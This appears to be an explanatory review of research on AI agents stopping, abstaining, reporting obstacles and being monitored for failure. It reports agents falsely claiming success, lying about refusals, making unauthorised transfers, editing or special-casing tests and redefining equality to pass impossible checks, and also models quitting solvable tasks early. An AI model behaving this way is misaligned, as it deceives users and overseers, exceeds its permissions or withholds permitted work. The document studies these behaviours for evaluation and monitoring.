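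A better argument for checking first is that a refusal comes before the executor has changed anything. This benefit isn't guaranteed either, because the gate could click and type on the live desktop. In one run, it left a temporary file and an open application.

### When agents hold back too often

On AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of paired tasks, the 17 models correctly handled an average of 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

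Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same paired score, 59.5% and 59.4%, but they made different errors. Gemini succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks it should do and correctly held back on 65.4% of those it shouldn't, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. Opus was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. A test with only impossible tasks would put Opus well ahead and miss its failures on nearly a quarter of the tasks it should do. Some of those failures may have been mistakes in carrying out the task rather than excessive caution.

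The average paired score depended heavily on the kind of obstacle. It was 67% when a necessary tool was missing and 28% when two sources conflicted. An agent can spot a missing tool by reading a short list, but to notice a conflict it has to compare facts from different places and decide that the difference matters.

Agents often had the information they needed to stop but carried on. Of the failures on obstacles that emerged during the run, 74% came after a tool had returned the decisive information. In some runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised $500 transfers in the simulated bank.

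Even an agent that holds back may not tell the user why. On tasks they shouldn't do, agents held back and said so in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8%, they took no forbidden action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification, so the user might not realise anything was wrong. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting, and in the remaining 2.6%, they took the forbidden action and then claimed to have refused it.

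### Claiming success instead

An agent that doesn't report an obstacle may invent a way past it. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze runs at points where the agent had enough evidence to realise that its goal was out of reach, for example when a form clearly lacked the field the user wanted to fill in. Each tested model then chose the next action, and another model judged whether the action fitted the evidence.

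The models that completed the full test based 41% to 65% of their actions on something they had invented, such as a button that wasn't on the page. In most other cases, the agent kept looking without inventing anything or reporting the problem. The published averages imply that no model reported the obstacle in much more than a fifth of cases. These figures are approximate because the judge agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

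A newer agent, Kumar and colleagues' system, behaved similarly over whole runs. Its gate failed to catch an infeasible task in seven runs, and the executor ended each one by claiming success. In four of those runs, the executor had correctly written in its reasoning that the task was infeasible.

The executor never used its "fail" tool in about 9,100 model calls, and contradictory instructions in its prompt may be part of the reason. The prompt told the executor to call "fail" as soon as it thought a task was infeasible, but later told it to trust the gate's verdict and use "fail" only for technical faults. An agent needs permission to declare a task impossible as well as a tool for doing so.

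False claims were just as common on feasible tasks that the agent failed to complete. Of 71 failed runs in total, 64 ended in a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Six other runs reached the step limit, and a content filter stopped the last one. Claims of success made within ten steps were correct 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after fifty steps. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception.

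On the same tasks, a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability came with less willingness to report trouble. But the comparison can't show that capability was the cause, because the two agents had different instructions, and the stronger one's prompt discouraged it from declaring a task infeasible.

Rates of false claims still vary widely among newer models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Results from different reports can be hard to compare, because the definition of a lie can change. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the organisation adopted a stricter definition of deception for its impossible coding task after OpenAI had published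 the first results. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

Claude models appear to have improved on a related measure, how often they summarize their coding work dishonestly. Claude Fable 5 did so in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's system card.

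Figures from ordinary use are lower, partly because most real tasks are possible. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. The figure covers several kinds of misbehaviour, including made-up research results. OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". The news site Forkast describes a case from OpenAI's system card in which the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't.

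### Passing the check without doing the task

If an automatic test decides whether a task is finished, an agent can also cheat on the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often programming agents do this, using tasks from two existing benchmarks with the tests changed so that no correct program can pass. One version changes the expected result of a single test, so that, for example, a function whose correct answer is 2 must return 3. The other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

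The agents had instructions to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They could still write a correct program, but it would fail the altered tests, so any pass was proof of cheating. For the bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers also confirmed that the known correct fix failed the altered tests.

On these tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test was altered and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of the shorter, self-contained LiveCodeBench problems when one test was altered. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or counted calls to a function so that the same input could give different answers. A few redefined equality in the program so that every comparison came out true.

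Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. It also raised success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, so a harness that prevents resubmission would lose some legitimate solutions.

Anthropic has run similar tests on newer models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following cheating rates on impossible tasks. In the computer-use tasks, an agent operates a graphical interface.

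| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, with an instruction against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every case, but telling a model not to cheat didn't always help. Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer-use tasks when the prompt told it not to. Cheating also happens outside artificial tests. Zhong and colleagues mention a developer who complained that a coding assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug.

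The wording of the instructions can greatly affect how often a model cheats. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt to pass all the tests, and 1% under a strict prompt to stop if a test was wrong. With the strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

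Zhong and colleagues got better results there by letting agents submit a fixed phrase that asked for human intervention and immediately ended the run. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The agents had already been told to stop if a test was wrong, but the harness had been sending them back to work after each failed submission, and the phrase gave them an alternative to cheating.

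The exit helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so some models need more than a way to stop. The exit also slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks, probably because agents sometimes used it on tasks they could have finished. Agents also declare solvable tasks impossible on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

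## Whether agents notice a dead end during a run

An agent that finds no obstacle before it starts may still get stuck later, sometimes through its own actions. To stop in time, it has to judge its chances of success from a history it produced itself. Researchers have tested this by giving agents a way to quit and by asking them at each step whether they still expect to succeed.

### An exit instruction or a separate check

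*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of letting an agent stop early. One adds an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to include the word "EXIT" in an action when the task looks complete or further progress is unlikely. The other leaves the agent's prompt unchanged. After each step, the same model reads the history in a separate call and answers "YES" or "NO" to whether the run should stop. A strict version of this question lists grounds for stopping, such as repeated actions or a goal that is now out of reach. In a combined setup, a "YES" from this check leads to an exit only if the agent confirms it.

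To measure the benefit, Lu and colleagues divided each task into subgoals and counted the steps after the last useful one:

redundant steps = *n*(total) − *n*(subgoal)

Here *n*(total) is the number of steps in the run and *n*(subgoal) is the step at which the agent last reached a new subgoal. A run that reaches its third of four subgoals at step 20 and fails at step 25 has five redundant steps. A successful run has no redundant steps by definition. If a run reaches no subgoal, all of its steps are redundant.

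The harm is the progress that an early exit prevents:

progress degradation = max(*PR*(reference) − *PR*(exit), 0)

*PR* is the share of subgoals the agent reaches, measured once without an exit option and once with one. If an agent reaches all four subgoals without the option but quits after three with it, the degradation is 25 percentage points. The formula leaves out tasks on which the agent did better with the option, so ordinary variation between runs produces some measured degradation even if the option does no harm.

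The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with a limit of 40 steps.

| | Success | Average steps | Redundant steps | Progress degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit option | 76.1% | 19.0 | 2.3 | – |
| Instruction only | 61.2% | 13.8 | 1.4 | 17.4 points |
| Check only | 70.2% | 13.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 points |
| Both | 80.6% | 17.0 | 1.5 | 5.8 points |

The check saved about as many steps as the instruction but reduced success by less than half as much. Some of the difference in success may come from the wording, because this model received a strict version of the instruction and a milder version of the check.

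The gain from using both was six tasks out of 134, and in the other four environments the combination lowered the same model's success by 6.6 to 15 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that the changed prompt may have made the agent's behaviour on ALFWorld more varied, which would have little to do with knowing when to stop.

The same option had very different effects on other models. The instruction cut Mistral 24B's success on ALFWorld from 58.2% to 31.3%, while the check lowered it only to 57.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the check did more harm. On BabyAI, a set of grid navigation tasks, it cut the average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6 and success from 41.1% to 16.1%.

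Stopping early is more useful when a better agent can use the remaining steps. When Mistral 24B stopped early on ALFWorld and Llama 3.1 70B took over within the same 40-step limit, success rose by more than 10% over Mistral working alone. Much of this gain presumably reflects Llama's greater ability, but Llama could help only because Mistral stopped before using up the steps.

All four models in these experiments date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. Later studies have tested more directly whether newer models notice a dead end.

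### Optimism and late recognition

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents estimate how much more of their budget they would need. After a run ended, the same model saw a replay of it one step at a time. At each step, it gave either a range for how much more budget the run would need or the answer "impossible". The estimates came after the run, so they couldn't affect it.

The study covered five models and four environments: Sokoban, the search task Search-R1, the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse where the agent manages stock, money and storage space. Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible" answer.

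| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | "Impossible" verdicts during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This drop measures the harm better than the last column, which counts individual estimates, because one wrong verdict can end a run. More savings didn't always mean more false alarms, as Gemini saved more than Qwen3-235B and raised fewer.

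The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench. On Search-R1 they were close to zero, because most runs there ended after a few turns. The figures count only the tokens in the runs themselves, not the extra tokens a harness uses if it asks for an estimate at every step.

In at least two-fifths of its failed runs, each model never judged the task "impossible". When the models did recognise failure, they tended to do so late. After using 60% of the budget, they still rated more than 70% of the failing runs as feasible, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

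Stopping early can save up to 64% of tokens even though agents recognize dead ends late, probably partly because the stopping rule acts on the first "impossible" verdict, even if the model would have reversed it a step later. A few scattered early verdicts can therefore end many runs while most estimates still rate the task as possible. Long runs also make up more of the token total, so stopping them can save more.

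The cost estimates had the same bias. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of the run, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic.

Some models predicted feasibility better after seeing more of the run, while others did worse. Gemini's score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher over all steps than at the first step, whereas Qwen3-235B's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower. Being better at the task did not guarantee better predictions either. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs on SWE-bench, but Gemini was better at predicting which of its own attempts would fail.

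Other researchers have found the same optimism but disagree about whether it fades during a run. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models expected almost complete success before they started. They lowered their forecasts towards the real outcome as they worked, but remained overconfident on average. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as a multi-step task went on.

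Agents are still overconfident after they finish the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini agents judging completed attempts predicted a success rate of 77% when the actual rate was 22%. Their estimates tended to be more realistic when they were asked to look for bugs in the work.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own failure, but perhaps not the ability that matters most at a dead end. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an ALFWorld agent for confidence that matched the final outcome of the run. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more difficulty telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. An agent at a dead end needs this second ability because only its current attempt has gone wrong.

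### Having the evidence and not using it

Agents sometimes keep working after they have enough evidence to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested programming agents on repair tasks that the researchers had blocked, for instance by making the source code read-only. The correct response was to hand the task to a person. When a blocker required outside help, agents collected enough evidence to show it in 98.6% of runs, but still used up their whole budget in 33.5%. They continued calling tools for dozens of steps after the results had shown that they needed help.

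In their paired tasks, Liu and colleagues did not find that obstacles were harder to notice when they appeared during a run. A read-only file at least produces an error message that identifies the problem, while a dead end often produces no message or one that suggests a different problem.

### Dead ends that the game doesn't announce

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games. The agents saw screenshots, played by clicking and dragging, and had an hour for each set of levels. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, completed 91.7% of the sets. A human player completed every set, including the hard levels of Bolt Unscrew, which no agent finished.

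In Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player removes the boards by moving screws into a few free holes. Releasing a board can open up more holes, but a move that releases nothing uses one up. When no hole is left, the level is lost, and the game rejects every further move without reporting the loss.

Agents often lost a level with a move that looked useful. In one set of attempts, they made 73 moves when only one hole was free, and 55 of those moves filled it and ended the level. For 28 of the 55, the agent had written that the move would release a board.

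Dead ends are a normal part of this game (the human reached one in 52 of 69 attempts), so noticing one and starting again matters more than avoiding it.

Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6 Sol at 24 positions that were lost according to the game's own records, and gave it five minutes. It played each position three times: once with no hint, once with a message that the board couldn't be completed and needed recovery, and once with the same message plus the name of the restart button.

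| Hint | Restarted promptly | Back on a playable board within five minutes | Explained the failure as a missed click or similar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| The board is lost | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| The board is lost; use the restart button | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Naming the button made no difference, so the agent evidently knew how to restart. It hadn't worked out that it should.

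Zhang and colleagues propose that the agent kept trying one hole after another because the game rejects every move on a lost board, and a rejected move looks the same as a click that missed its target. Agents that operate a screen do miss targets, so trying again is usually sensible. Seven of the eight runs that recovered without a hint had correctly stated that the holes were full.

The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The hint told the agent both what was wrong and that it had to recover, so the agent could have obeyed without revising its view of the board. The agent never restarted on 12 solvable boards, so it wasn't restarting indiscriminately. But the experiment didn't include false hints that a solvable board was lost, so it can't show whether the agent would have checked the hint against the board.

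Recovery also varied by model. In a smaller test with six lost boards per model, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered from five without a hint, GPT-5.6 Sol from two and GPT-5.6 Luna from none. With the hint, the three models together recovered from 16 of 18.

The hint did not help in Nut and Bolt, where the player sorts coloured nuts onto bolts. None of the three models recovered in any of 27 trials, even when the message named the restart button. In the full-length games, however, agents got out of 80 of 83 Nut and Bolt dead ends by restarting or undoing moves. Those games used more models and a different harness, and they allowed an hour rather than five minutes. The shorter trials may therefore understate how often agents recover when they have more time to find out that nothing works.

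### Restarting into the same dead end

Getting back to a playable board rarely led to a better attempt. After a hint, GPT-5.6 Sol got back to one in 45 runs, but in 34 of those it then built a new dead end, typically about two minutes after the restart. In 29 of the 34, it made visible progress first.

None of the 153 runs from lost boards across both games completed the level, but the time limit left little room to finish. The longest of GPT-5.6 Sol's 72 main runs had only 24 actions, and the known solution to the first hard level takes 16 moves. The new dead ends are stronger evidence of poor planning, because the time limit can't have caused them.

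Zhang and colleagues tested whether remembering a failed attempt helps an agent on the next one. They restarted the board after each of 24 failures and gave GPT-5.6 Sol either no memory of the attempt, its ordinary history, or its own summary of the failure. It completed no level under any condition, and 79% of the retries ended in exactly the same dead end as before. A repeat with three models brought the total to 126 retries without a completion. In that repeat, the agents returned to the old dead end in 12 of 18 retries without memory, 16 of 18 with the history and 15 of 18 with the summary. The samples are too small to show that memory did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

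The summaries suggest why. In all 24, the agent wrongly attributed the failure to faulty execution or missing observations, such as a click that hadn't registered, and passed that explanation on to the next attempt. It never mentioned that the holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it told the next attempt to resume the old one. In some cases the agent may have had little chance of recognizing the dead end, because the history often ended before the final lost position appeared, although earlier screenshots in several histories already showed the holes filling up.

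A stronger model with more time can eventually stop repeating a dead end. On another hard level, GPT-6 Astra, which could also write and run code, reached the same dead end in its first five attempts and cleared the level on the eighth. The human made the same mistake once, changed the opening moves and cleared it on the third attempt.

Ignorance of the rules explains only part of the problem. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a card with each game's rules raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents judge a move by visible progress rather than by the options it leaves open. For example, an agent may know that a screw needs an empty hole but not see that the last empty hole is worth saving.

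### Models that quit the puzzles early

Some models made the opposite error on the same benchmark, ending most of their runs long before the hour was up. Every level was solvable, and the instructions said that neither repeated failure nor elapsed time was a reason to stop. The table covers eight of the ten general-purpose models, playing without code. Runs that ended early include both false claims of completion and decisions to give up.

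| Model | Sets completed | Runs ended early | Median time of early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 0 of 16 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 0 of 16 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 1 of 16 | 21 minutes |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 0 of 16 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 9 of 16 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0% | 10 of 16 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.9% | 11 of 16 | 20 minutes |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9% | 2 of 16 | 27 minutes |

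GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna ended all their unsuccessful runs themselves. A low success rate doesn't explain this, because GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded as rarely as GPT-6 Luna but seldom quit.

GPT-5.6 Terra lost its lead by stopping early. After 15 minutes, it had completed 53.6% of the levels and Qwen3.8 Flash 31.5%, but Qwen kept playing and finished with 67.2% to Terra's 61.3%. Some of the runs that stopped early would have failed anyway, so not every early exit was a false abort. Terra also recovered best from lost boards without a hint, so noticing a dead end and being willing to keep playing appear to be separate traits.

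### Sunk costs and persistence

People often continue a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Economists call unrecoverable money or effort a sunk cost, and a rational decision ignores it. Language models might have learned this habit from human writing, which could also explain why some agents keep working after they reach a dead end.

LLMs show little sign of the sunk-cost effect in simple written scenarios. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-120B whether to continue failing projects, with and without a sentence about earlier investment. Across 12 conditions, that sentence changed the rate of continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in humans. Bose also cites a study of eight models that found weak or negligible effects.

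These scenarios made the decision easy, though, because they stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise restarted almost every time once a message said that the board was lost. Without such a message, an agent in the middle of a run has to judge its prospects itself. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high. These results suggest that agents often keep going because they overestimate their chances, and that attachment to past effort plays a smaller part.

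Other experiments do show persistence when the model has to work out the prospects for itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. A net holds only one kind, and switching to another kind empties it. Suppose a net needs 33 animals and already holds 20 crabs. If each round now offers one crab or eight fish, the player should switch, because finishing with crabs would take 13 more rounds and starting again with fish would take five.

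The researchers calculated how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. For a perfect player, this value is zero. It averaged 3.2 for humans and 4.6 for GPT-5, which stayed with a choice longer and filled fewer nets than humans did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B were close to the human value, at 2.5 and 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its first choice throughout 30 of 40 games and switched only once in each of the other ten. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too soon.

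A model could stay too long in this game because it tends to repeat its previous answer, whatever was in the net, rather than because of sunk costs. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes a similar tendency in research agents, which it calls inertia bias, to stick to their own earlier search or plan after new results show that they should change course. Its test keeps the task and search results the same and varies only whether the earlier search appears as the model's own action.

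A wrong initial lead can also hurt accuracy, though the effect differs sharply between models. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points but had no detected effect on Claude Opus 5.

Social setting can matter more than past spending. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing choice. OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive dividing $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if it had made the earlier choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Humans in the original experiment did the opposite, investing most in their own failures.

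The result changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. As equal partners, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, but when one decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2%. A multi-agent system could therefore persist with a bad plan that each agent would have dropped alone.

In a final version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for over 20 years and faced a divorce, college fees and possible job loss. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This is weaker evidence of escalation than it appears, because the prompt changed many things at once. It also tied the executive's stock options to the failing division, which gave the character a financial reason to support it.

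## Failure monitors that stop a run from outside

Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, so a developer can use a failure monitor to decide when to stop a run. The monitor learns signs of failure from recorded runs and raises an alarm when a new run shows similar signs.

### Building a monitor

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for programming agents in a fairly typical way. They started with recorded runs on 4,867 bug-fixing tasks, where the benchmark's tests had already shown which runs succeeded. They cut each run into short windows containing the step number and the last three actions with their results. Every window from a failed run got the label "abort", and windows from successful runs got "continue" or, near the end, "deliver". They then trained small open models to predict the label.

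These labels are crude. If a run went wrong at step 30, its windows from step 5 are also labeled "abort", even though the run may still have been fine at that point.

Researchers usually judge such a predictor by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On SWE-bench Verified, training raised the StopLoss monitor's AUC from 0.49 to 0.62 for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna.

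A monitor can use its score to stop a run only once the developer sets a threshold. Developers usually fix the share of successful runs they are willing to lose and then catch as many failures as possible within that limit, as *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) does. The StopLoss monitor checks a run at step 5 and every third step after that, and a single alarm ends the run. Liang and colleagues therefore took the highest score that each successful run reached at any check. With 90 successful runs and a 5% limit, the monitor may stop four of them, so the threshold goes just above the fifth-highest of these scores.

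Setting the limit for each check separately would not work, because false aborts add up across checks. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs finish. Together they let 98% finish if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

Checking that a monitor meets a strict limit on false aborts also takes a lot of data. If a monitor lets a share *ρ* of successful runs finish, the chance that it lets all of *n* such runs finish is *ρⁿ*. To be 95% confident that it lets at least 98% finish, a developer needs *n* large enough that 0.98ⁿ is below 5%, which means 149 successful runs without a false abort. Showing that it lets at least 99% finish, with the same confidence, takes 299. These runs must not have been used to choose the threshold.

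### What monitors use to predict failure

The signals that take the least computation to collect are numbers the model already produces. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to save battery power for agents that run on a user's own laptop, so the monitor itself had to use almost no energy. At each step it records the ten lowest probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, the number of tokens, and the overlap with the previous step. The overlap is the length of the longest token sequence the two steps share, divided by the length of the earlier step. A set of decision trees then makes one prediction at a chosen step.

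The monitor's AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7 for agents using 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. It could cut wasted energy by 18–25%, depending on the benchmark, while stopping fewer than 5% of successful runs. Wasted energy includes the energy used by successful runs that the monitor stopped, so false aborts reduce the saving. Pham and colleagues found these savings by varying the threshold on the test runs, and a threshold fixed beforehand would probably do somewhat worse. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the monitor predicted no better than chance.

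A monitor can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these for three small models playing a crafting game and shopping online. With limits meant to keep 90% of successful runs, their monitor saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens, and with a 95% target it saved 14% to 45%. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have. The StopLoss monitor doesn't need that access because it reads only the text of the run.

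*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) also discards most of the text. It reduces each message to an activity, such as "search", "edit" or "submit", and counts how often each activity follows another. This produces a state machine whose current state is the latest activity, with 25 states for SWE-agent. A classifier uses features such as unusual transitions, error rates and message lengths in each state. On complete runs, it reached an AUC of 0.80 for SWE-agent and 0.94 for a simulated telecom help desk.

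However, a complete run can no longer be stopped, and the live version did much worse. It uses simple rules, mainly a limit on how much the agent cycles through the same states. On SWE-agent it caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often. Out of 1,000 such runs, the monitor would stop about 805 of the 843 that were going to fail and about 132 (84%) of the 157 that were going to succeed.

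With the strictest threshold, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures and raised no false alarms. This setting is more useful, but the test set contained only about 63 successful runs, too few to rule out a false abort rate of nearly 5%.

### Savings and lost successes

Liang and colleagues tested their monitor on recorded runs by calculating what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run when the monitor raised an alarm. The table covers two agents on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Cost per solved task includes the cost of monitoring.

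| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, the monitor stopped more good runs than bad ones. It cut total spending by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%, so the cost per solved task fell by almost a quarter. This is a good result for someone with an endless supply of interchangeable tasks, but a poor one for someone who needs specific bugs fixed.

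The monitor used the same threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna on both benchmarks and had nearly the same AUC, but it stopped 1% of successful runs on Verified and 28% on Pro, against a target of 5%. Successful runs on Pro were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and their scores may also have been higher. A developer can't assume that a threshold set on one kind of task will meet the target false-alarm rate on another.

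One understandable false alarm came in a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where the agent was struggling with a terminal that kept echoing its keystrokes. The monitor gave the run a failure score of 0.955 at step 20, but the agent's fix eventually passed the tests. The monitor also missed a failed run in which the agent had reported that its own tests passed and that it was ready to finish.

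Liang and colleagues derive a simple condition for when stopping lowers the cost per solved task. Let *g* be the share of execution cost that the alarms avoid, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of execution cost, and *r* the share of successful runs lost. The new cost per solved task, relative to the old one, is

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

This is below 1 only if *g* > *m* + *r*, so accurate prediction alone does not guarantee a saving. Claude Opus 5, prompted to judge runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, had the highest AUC in the study at 0.75. Its alarms avoided 16% of the execution cost, but its judgments cost the equivalent of 45%, and cost per solved task rose by 35%. A check by the StopLoss monitor costs about $0.0002, far less than a call to any of the judges.

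The monitor also pays off only if a solved task is worth very little. The 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified cost $28.44 in total, or about nine cents per success. The monitor saved roughly $1.55 and lost three correct fixes, so it breaks even at about 50 cents per fix.

Even that saving may be too high, because Liang and colleagues charged cached input at the full price. If that overstates execution costs sevenfold, as in Kumar and Pandey's simulation, monitoring costs about seven times as much relative to execution as the study assumed. The saving on Verified would then disappear, since an increase of less than four times is enough to eliminate it. The savings on Pro would remain, since they persisted when Liang and colleagues multiplied the monitoring cost by ten.

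### Why better agents make a monitor less useful

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of runs that would succeed and 40% of runs that would fail, and the harness stops every flagged run. The monitor's effect on 1,000 runs depends on how often the agent would otherwise succeed.

| Agent's success rate | Good runs stopped | Bad runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 of 600 | 160 of 400 |
| 90% | 45 of 900 | 40 of 100 |

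The monitor is equally accurate in both rows, but the better agent fails less often, so the monitor catches fewer failing runs and stops more successful ones by mistake. When the agent's success rate is above 89%, the monitor stops more successful runs than failing ones.

If each stopped run saves $1, the monitor saves $190 with the weaker agent but loses 30 successes, so it is worth using if a success is worth less than about $6.30. With the better agent, it saves $85 but loses 45 successes, so a success would have to be worth less than about $1.90.

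A developer can respond by raising the threshold, which reduces false aborts but lets more failures through. The threshold therefore needs resetting whenever the agent improves, even if the tasks stay the same.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A more serious objection is that if some tasks almost always fail, a monitor can get a high AUC by recognising those tasks, without using any information about how the current run is going.

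*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates a monitor's ability to recognize hard tasks from its ability to recognize failing runs, using benchmarks where the same agent attempts each task several times. Pooled AUC, the usual measure, compares every failed run with every successful run, whatever the task. Within-task AUC compares a failed run only with successful runs by the same agent on the same task.

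In this invented example, two monitors score four runs of each of two tasks. Monitor A gives every run of a task the same score, while Monitor B's score depends on what happens in the run.

| Runs | Failure score from A | Failure score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, 3 successes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Easy task, 1 failure | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Hard task, 1 success | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Hard task, 3 failures | 0.75 | 0.5 |
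| **Pooled AUC** | **0.75** | **0.72** |
| **Within-task AUC** | **0.50** | **1.00** |

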